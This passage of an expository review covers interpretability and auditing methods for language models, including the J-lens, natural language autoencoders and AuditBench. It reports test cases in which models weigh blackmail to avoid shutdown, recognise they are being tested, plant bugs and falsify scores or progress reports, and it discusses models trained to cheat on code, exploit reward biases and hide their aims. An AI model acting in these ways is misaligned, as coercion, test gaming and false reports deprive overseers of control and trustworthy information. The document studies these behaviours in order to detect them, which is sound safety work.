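The 25 active vectors also do not stand for 25 separate ideas. When a model had read only the first word of a list, "shark", the reading included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists from a single category, nearly all 80 words appeared in the reading within the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared across all layers combined, and one or two at any single layer. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that the contents may be best understood as one overall context. A word in a reading is therefore better evidence that the model is representing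 a related subject than that it is representing that particular word.

### Swapping a step the model never writes

McCoy and colleagues' formula describes how a model stores the words of a question. The J-lens can also pick up results a model works out for itself. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the reading at the last token showed 21, 42, and 49 at successively later layers.

Gurnee and colleagues test whether the model uses such intermediate results by swapping them. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" does not contain the word "spider", but the J-lens finds it in the model's internal state. Suppose that the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state is (3, 0, 2). The state then contains three units of "spider", no "ant", and a remainder of (0, 0, 2). Exchanging the two amounts gives three units of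 "ant" plus the same remainder, or (1.8, 2.4, 2). Dot products would give the wrong amounts, because the "spider" and "ant" vectors overlap and the original state therefore has a dot product of 1.8 with "ant" despite containing none.

After the swap, the model answered "6" instead of "8". On 50 such questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

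A swap could also succeed if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8". In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the animals worked earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number.

The next experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the state. The researchers made an ordinary probe for each unspoken concept by averaging states from other prompts that implied it. They then split each probe into its J-space part, which held about 10–15% of the variation, and the remainder. The table shows how often each swap led to the predicted answer on 90 questions:

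| What the researchers swapped | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60 |
| J-space part of the probe | 61 |
| Remainder of the probe | 28 |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6 |

The last row suggests that even the remainder works mostly by changing the J-space in later layers. This is good evidence that a small part of the state can matter more to an answer than a much larger one. The amount of variation a dictionary explains may therefore be a poor way to judge it.

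The swaps were much less reliable in a broader test, which applied them to questions about different properties of one thing, such as a country's capital, language and continent. They succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates the result with a swap from France to China that changed all the answers correctly. But countries were the most successful of the four categories, with 42 successes in 48 trials. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the reading. Swaps between numbers never worked at normal strength, possibly because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space or because its vectors for them differ from the J-lens vectors.

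Some behaviour does not depend on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. It still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A model can also use a fact without any sign of it in the J-space. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width even though no numbers appeared in the reading. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer.

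### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, across bands of layers of varying width. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the edit would not simply block the answer.

Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent, and its predictions at most positions in ordinary text changed far less than on multi-step questions. Its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage stayed close to normal. Its accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero when the band was widest. It did much worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarizing, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on school mathematics problems dropped less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate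 results.

The researchers interpret this as a difference between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But most of the tasks on which performance held up require the model to choose among given options or copy part of a text, while most of those on which it fell require the model to find its own words. Removing vectors that stand for words might damage performance on the second group even if those tasks need little reasoning. Performance on trivia questions without answer options also fell below Haiku's level, which fits poorly with the summary's claim that recalling simple facts does not need the J-space.

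### Readings from safety evaluations

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "black", the first part of "blackmail". At the shutdown notice, it showed "threat" and "survival". Just before the model began writing, it showed words including "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

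Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was considering coercion. But anyone reading these emails might think of blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt it in any of 180 runs, so a monitor that treated these words as a plan would have raised a false alarm.

The readings also included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the vectors for about 30 such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The readings therefore led to an edit with a serious effect, which matters to anyone relying on the original score of zero. The edit may have stopped the model from recognizing the test, or mainly from writing "this is a test" in its reasoning, which could itself discourage blackmail. The researchers compared the edited model with an unaltered one, so the result does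 not show what removing the vectors for 30 unrelated words would have done. Even after the edit, the model usually refused on ethical grounds.

In other cases, the readings helped explain behaviour after the fact. An auditing program gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic, and the model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the search results, which suggests that the model had classified them as an attempt to manipulate it. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant one. The reading contained "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before its text mentioned any deception. When the model falsified a performance score, the readings included "manipulation" and "realistic".

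The researchers chose these examples from many tokens and layers. They say some readings make no sense to them and that they have not measured how often this happens, so these examples cannot show how reliable a typical reading is.

### Models trained to misbehave

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-lens on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One model was trained on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then practiced such tasks and did cheat. When it was given ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answer. These words were almost absent from the J-lens readings of a normal model.

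These words were already common after the model had trained on the documents and before it had practised any coding. They could therefore reflect the subject of its training more than an intention to deceive the user. Researchers could test this by training another model on documents that describe the same cheating and condemn it, then checking whether the same words appear.

The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model, and neither word appeared with the logit lens. The researchers knew the hidden aim and counted words that matched it. Auditors who did not know it would have to notice these two words among others such as "chat", "assistant"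 and "prompt".

The J-lens can also guide training. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They did not ask for reflections in the tests that followed. On transcripts in which an agent had planted a software bug and then had to report its progress, the model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the planted bug as real. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active in its J-space. Removing the vectors for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25. On a second test, which involved hidden instructions to deceive users, removing the vectors reversed only part of the improvement.

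This is strong evidence that the training worked partly through these vectors. Such training also creates a version of the problem simulus raised about Steerling-8B. If developers train a model to have "honest" in its J-space, an auditor who later finds the word there has weaker evidence that the model is honest.

### What a list of words leaves out

The binding problem affects these readings too. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "spider", "legs" and "eight" can appear together in a reading that doesn't show how they are related. An auditor who sees "threat", "executive" and "blackmail" would not know whether the reading is about the model making the threat or receiving it. The model may well store that information, but the J-lens treats the J-space as a bag of separate words.

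The lens is also limited to single-token concepts, so "blackmail" appears only as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". The researchers built two extensions to address this. The *template lens* makes a vector for a longer word by averaging the states at points where the model is about to output it. This worked, but the lens sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The *oracle lens* uses two more trained models to describe a state in a few short phrases. On the blackmail emails, it produced "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him", which restore some of the missing relations. Its phrases explained 31% of the variation in Haiku's states, after a rescaling.

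In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the readings are mostly noise. These layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may describe their long route to the output too poorly. An experiment that blended the input vectors of two countries in different proportions gives some support to the first explanation. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the model it switched sharply from one country to the other. The researchers measured this without the J-lens, so the lens did not create the boundary.

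A clearly readable word can also be hard to interpret. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence, the concept usually appeared in the readings anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials. "Damn" never appeared when they told the model to think about the concept. The model may have noticed its failure, or the instruction alone may have produced the word. The researchers say they have not shown that the failure caused it.

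### Outside reviews and replications

In one of the outside reviews Anthropic published with the paper, Neel Nanda reports replicating the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He finds the evidence overwhelming that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, which he thinks the J-space approximates. He plans to use the J-lens in audits of Google's Gemini, mainly to generate hypotheses, and expects it to miss important things and produce many false positives.

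In some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined in the replication, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. Gurnee and colleagues had used the difference between those two swaps to argue that the intermediate concept's vector did not simply contain the answer. Nanda still thinks their account is more likely, but the control may not hold for every prompt or model.

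Others have tried the method on smaller models. *JLence* reimplements it from scratch and runs it on a Mac with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. *J-Space*, an introductory article, reproduces a small example on an open model. The amount of data required is not a serious obstacle, since Gurnee and colleagues found that ten texts were enough for the method to outperform both older lenses.

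The newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports criticisms by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, including that the simpler logit lens already finds much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues concede this. In their tests on six kinds of prompt, the J-lens found hidden intermediate concepts more often than the logit lens on all six, but only modestly more often on two. Hoel also objects that the researchers chose the boundaries of the J-space's working layers after seeing the results. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate dispute over whether the J-space has anything to do with consciousness, as its comparison with the brain's "global workspace" might suggest.

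### Emotion vectors

Researchers at Anthropic have also used concept vectors chosen in advance. Earlier in 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues published a study of 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dehaene and Naccache cite it as evidence that the strength of an emotion in the model varies continuously.

The main difficulty is knowing whose emotion a vector represents. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the study found that the same direction encodes an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. They consider this consistent with the assistant being just one character among many. If the desperation vector is active when a user writes about a desperate night, the reading could describe the user correctly but reveal nothing about how the assistant will act. An auditor would need a second reading that links the emotion to its owner, as Feng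 and colleagues' tags link names to countries.

In the J-space experiments, removing active J-lens vectors made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical, but it did the same to descriptions of other people's experiences, so it apparently affected how the model writes about experience in general. Assistant training does seem to make the assistant's reactions more prominent in J-space, though. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the trained assistant's J-space contained "unsafe" and "WARNING" while it was still reading the message. The version without assistant training had "pain" and "feels" at the same word.

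### Descriptions in sentences

A sentence can express relations that a list of words cannot. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a model's internal state and another to rebuild the state from the description. The pair, called a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a paragraph of text in place of a list of feature strengths.

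Both parts begin as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives the state in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, produces a state from the description. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received such a state as input. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each state. After this training, the reconstructed states explain about 30–40% of the variation in the original states.

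Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt state ĥ is to the original:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce the same error. By the end of training, the pair explains 60–80% of the variation. A further penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its starting style, which helps keep the text readable.

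The reward does not require the description to be true. Suppose a state for a text about a royal dynasty is (3, 0). Given the true description "a text about the dynasty", the reconstructor might produce (2, 0), a squared error of 1. If the description instead names a king who is not in the text, the reconstructor might produce (2.9, 0.4), a squared error of only 0.17, because the name evokes the dynasty more strongly. Training would then favour the false description.

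The researchers observed errors of this sort. For a text that mentioned a dynasty, an NLA's output could include the false claim that the text named a specific king. They found that false claims usually fit the theme of the text, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for themes and repetition, which gives up some of the precision that sentences seem to offer.

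Claims about the text are easy to check, but claims about what the model is computing are much harder, since the computation might involve something that isn't in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, therefore does not call a description false just because it is implausible, even if it says that a baking recipe is about dogs.

NLAs have nevertheless led to discoveries that researchers could confirm by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Researchers can also use the descriptions to change a model's output. When Opus 4.6 was about to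 rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed the model's internal state from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the actual state. This changed the rhyme about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

### Checking readings without a known answer

Laboratory tests usually begin with a concept the researcher chose and a known right answer. Observing a deployed model can reveal a problem nobody thought to test for, such as the mistranslated training data, and it covers behaviour that arose through ordinary training. But there is no known answer to check whether the model really represented a situation as a test or a user as a Russian speaker. Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiments on Claude itself, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights.

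Researchers can still predict how a reading should vary. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score for suspicion of being tested, based on how strongly the J-lens favours "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score in all 11 sets they tried, clearly in eight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern with NLAs. These results support the readings, but they could also arise if the score responds to artificial-looking text whether or not the model concludes anything from it. The score also only partly separated tests from real use. Twelve of 16 evaluations scored above Anthropic's internal coding sessions, but only ten scored above its internal chat conversations.

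Another check is to compare the two tools. NLAs flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts as showing unspoken suspicion. The J-lens score distinguished these from other positions with an AUC of 0.853. That much overlap would be a problem for a monitor. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the 198 would also flag about 6,500 others. Some of those might be cases that the NLAs missed, but a person would have to examine them all to find out.

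Gurnee and colleagues also gave each tool to an automated investigator, which had to judge 18 claims about six Opus 4.6 transcripts. With the J-lens, it did about as well as with NLAs on four transcripts but much worse on two. One of the two was the Russian answer. According to the answer key, the model represented the user as Russian before the first obvious clue, the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing Russian that early, so the investigator rejected the claim.

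Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and the model still answered in Russian, which is independent evidence for the claim. But the answer key came from the NLA study, so the comparison favoured NLAs. When the two tools disagreed, the scores could not show whether the J-lens had missed a concept or the NLA had invented one.

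## Tests with people and auditors

When two reading tools disagree, one way to choose between them is to have people use each on the same task. The task needs a known right answer, such as finding a fault that another researcher planted, and someone else has to attempt it without either tool as a comparison. Measures of fit and steering cannot replace this test, because a user can learn nothing new from an accurate reading, or come away from it believing something false.

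### What people do with concept explanations

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People were more likely to accept a model's recommendation when they saw an explanation with it, even if the recommendation was wrong.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested concept bottlenecks with two groups of experts. One group saw the model's concepts and prediction, and the other could also correct the concepts. The first group agreed with the model 81% of the time, although the model was right in only about 70% of cases. These experts must have given the same wrong answer as the model in at least 11% of cases, more than a third of its errors. They might have made some of these mistakes without the model, since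 a case that is hard for a network may also be hard for an expert. The experts who could correct concepts agreed with the model's initial prediction only 66% of the time, and their answers were more accurate.

Correcting the concepts affected lay people differently. It raised agreement with the model in every group, but raised accuracy only for people who worked with an inaccurate model. Seeing the concepts without correcting them raised both. The paper suggests that experts treat the model as a second opinion, while lay people follow it when they are unsure. A test on one kind of user may therefore not predict how the other will behave.

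Trust ratings do not measure whether people's trust in a model is justified. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants marked brief arousals in sleep recordings. Their average trust was 7.3 for a model without explanations, 8.8 for one with explanations, and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. One participant judged that the model had marked 95% of the events correctly, but performed poorly when using it. The researchers interpreted this as misplaced trust.

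A list of words is even easier to misinterpret. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) reports interviews with people who had seen which words a model relied on to detect fake reviews. The participants often ignored the words or made up reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. When a language model suggested broader patterns behind the words, eight participants began to reason about those patterns and compare them with their own views. The patterns were only conjectures, so the interviews show that people can use such descriptions, but not that the descriptions were true. An auditor with a J-lens list has much the same problem as the participants who saw only words.

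People can also use far fewer concepts than most methods supply. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) put the limit at 32 or fewer, when methods for image models used hundreds or thousands. Steerling-8B can use up to 160 concepts for a single token, so even one sentence can involve more than a reader can take in. Software can shorten the list, but it may leave out concepts the auditor needs.

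Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network recognizes bedrooms more reliably than pillows, it is doubtful that it classified a room as a bedroom because it detected a pillow.

### Guide Labs' test of its concept names

Guide Labs asked people whether the names in its concept library make sense. Its researchers sampled 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest. For each concept, they listed the words most typical of the texts that carry its label, using the ratio

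lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "rent" makes up 2% of the words in texts about tenants and landlords but 0.1% of the words in all texts, its lift is 20.

In the first phase, nine annotators saw only these words. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed one concept. The average rating was 3.52. Annotators found a recognizable concept in 55% of their responses, called 27% borderline and rejected 17% as incoherent. Their agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, which means that about 43% of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between concepts and the rest from differences between raters.

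In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted each list, without knowing where the names came from. Nobody rated a name they had written.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' library, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |
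| Generic filler | 1.62 |

Raters scored the library's name above a human-written one in 62% of paired comparisons. In a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and concepts, the odds of a higher rating were 2.38 times as high for the library's names as for human-written ones (95% interval 1.23 to 4.01). The library's names scored about half a point higher for coherent word lists and 0.22 points higher for incoherent ones. Guide Labs takes this as a sign that the language model named real patterns, since a model that only wrote fluent phrases should have had the same advantage on both kinds of list.

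The second phase covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library. Science concepts make up 38% of the library but only a tenth of the original sample, so the averages may not hold for the whole library. Guide Labs adds that some concepts need expertise the raters may have lacked, and that the study supports the naming procedure but does not confirm every name.

None of the raters had to predict or correct a model's output. Someone can agree that "tenant-landlord legal relations" suits a list containing "rent" and "lease" and still be unable to tell from the concept's score whether the model will say that the landlord may keep the deposit. The study is good evidence that most of the names are readable, which an explanation needs, but it did not test whether they help explain the model's output.

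### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing exercises test usefulness more directly. Researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, a model had a hidden objective, which was to exploit the system that scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, but four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed. A team also cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

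Researchers can run an automated auditor many times, starting afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave the same exercise to a language model equipped with conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. It succeeded in only 13% of runs, and one weakness was that it tended to fix on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic describes interpretability tools and a search through the training data as key to success. Outside auditors rarely have access to training data. Anthropic also developed the agent on this exercise, so its success rate on a new one may be lower than 42%.

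In a smaller test, from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model gives hints about a secret word that it has learned never to say. An automated auditor guesses the word from a single exchange, or from what a tool extracts from the model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduces a tool for such tasks, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Its accuracy on the secret-word test was 21%, compared with 4% for the next-best interpretability method. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, it matched or beat the best method without internal access. That method simply had the model complete a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is".

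### AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 models, enough to compare tools more systematically. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing code that passes only the given tests. They planted each behaviour with either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by also penalizing confessions. Combining the two planting methods with the two methods of preventing confessions gives four models per behaviour.

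The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools never looked inside the model:

| Extra tool | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0 |
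| Model writes the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Model continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

For the three best tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. Success fell to about 35% when the auditor had to write its own prompts, so the variety of prompts seems to matter more than the technique.

Five tools read or changed internal states: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

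| Behaviour planted with | Trained not to confess by | Change from conversation alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Imitation | less than 1 |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 |

Each row covers 14 models, so gains and losses nearly cancel out. Honesty steering lowered the average because it made models report faults they did not have, which the auditor then pursued. The other four tools averaged just under 40%, slightly better than conversation alone but far below the best prompting tools.

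Internal readings helped the auditor find some behaviours but not others. One model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditor found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI policy, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two prompting tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no internal tool helped the auditor find this. When the auditor had the model write users' messages, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs.

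A tool can also show relevant evidence that the auditor fails to use. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as auditors become more capable. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger one might make better use of the same features.

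The success rates would also be less reassuring to someone who had to act on an auditor's findings. A run could count as successful even with nine wrong guesses, and because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, five models are a small sample, and the saboteurs hadn't been trained in concealment.

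### Planted and natural behaviour

All these exercises rely on planted behaviours resembling ones that arise by themselves. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They trained models of about a billion parameters to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, to favour Italian food or to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

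Activation oracles still did much better on some models than on others. They identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in models of a different design that had learned it from the first models' answers. The J-lens, the logit lens and steering showed similar differences. In one method, the researchers put the quirk into the model's original training data, which is probably closer to how a natural fault develops, and these models were often among the hardest to read. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that, in models that answer medical questions, measures of how realistic a planted behaviour is correlate with how easily auditors find it.

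*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by studying behaviour that nobody planted. In one case, the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a programming function, randomNum(max, min), that adds its second input to a random whole number below its first. The model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names apparently caused the mistake.

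From many such experiments, the researchers made 1,294 claims that a particular edit to a prompt would change a particular behaviour. Another model had to estimate the probability that each claim was true, either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of an interpretability tool. The table gives the AUC, where guessing scores 0.5:

| Predictor | Conversation alone | Activation oracle | NLA | Sparse autoencoder |
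|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Changing the number of tool uses or tokens read made no difference.

The tools' outputs usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions stated the cause for only three. Without such a statement, Opus became more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour.

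Some readings were misleading. When a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter.

Planted behaviours are easier to find than natural mistakes partly because fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject often leaves that subject active in its internal states, even when the prompt is unrelated. An auditor can then look for concepts that seem out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. Natural mistakes are usually caused by something in the prompt, so the relevant concepts look ordinary.

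Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs help find explanations. They took four cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of odd behaviour, including the faulty translations behind Claude's Russian answers. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In each case, the explanation credited to the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An NLA might still help an auditor decide which guess is right, but the prediction test measured something close to this.

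The prediction test has limits. It excludes steering and other interventions, because they come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. Some results may be impossible to predict by any method. Anyone who can run the model could also edit the prompt and see the result, so they don't need a concept reading to answer these questions. Readings would be more valuable where no clean experiment exists, for example in deciding whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour, but in such cases there is no known answer to check the reading against.
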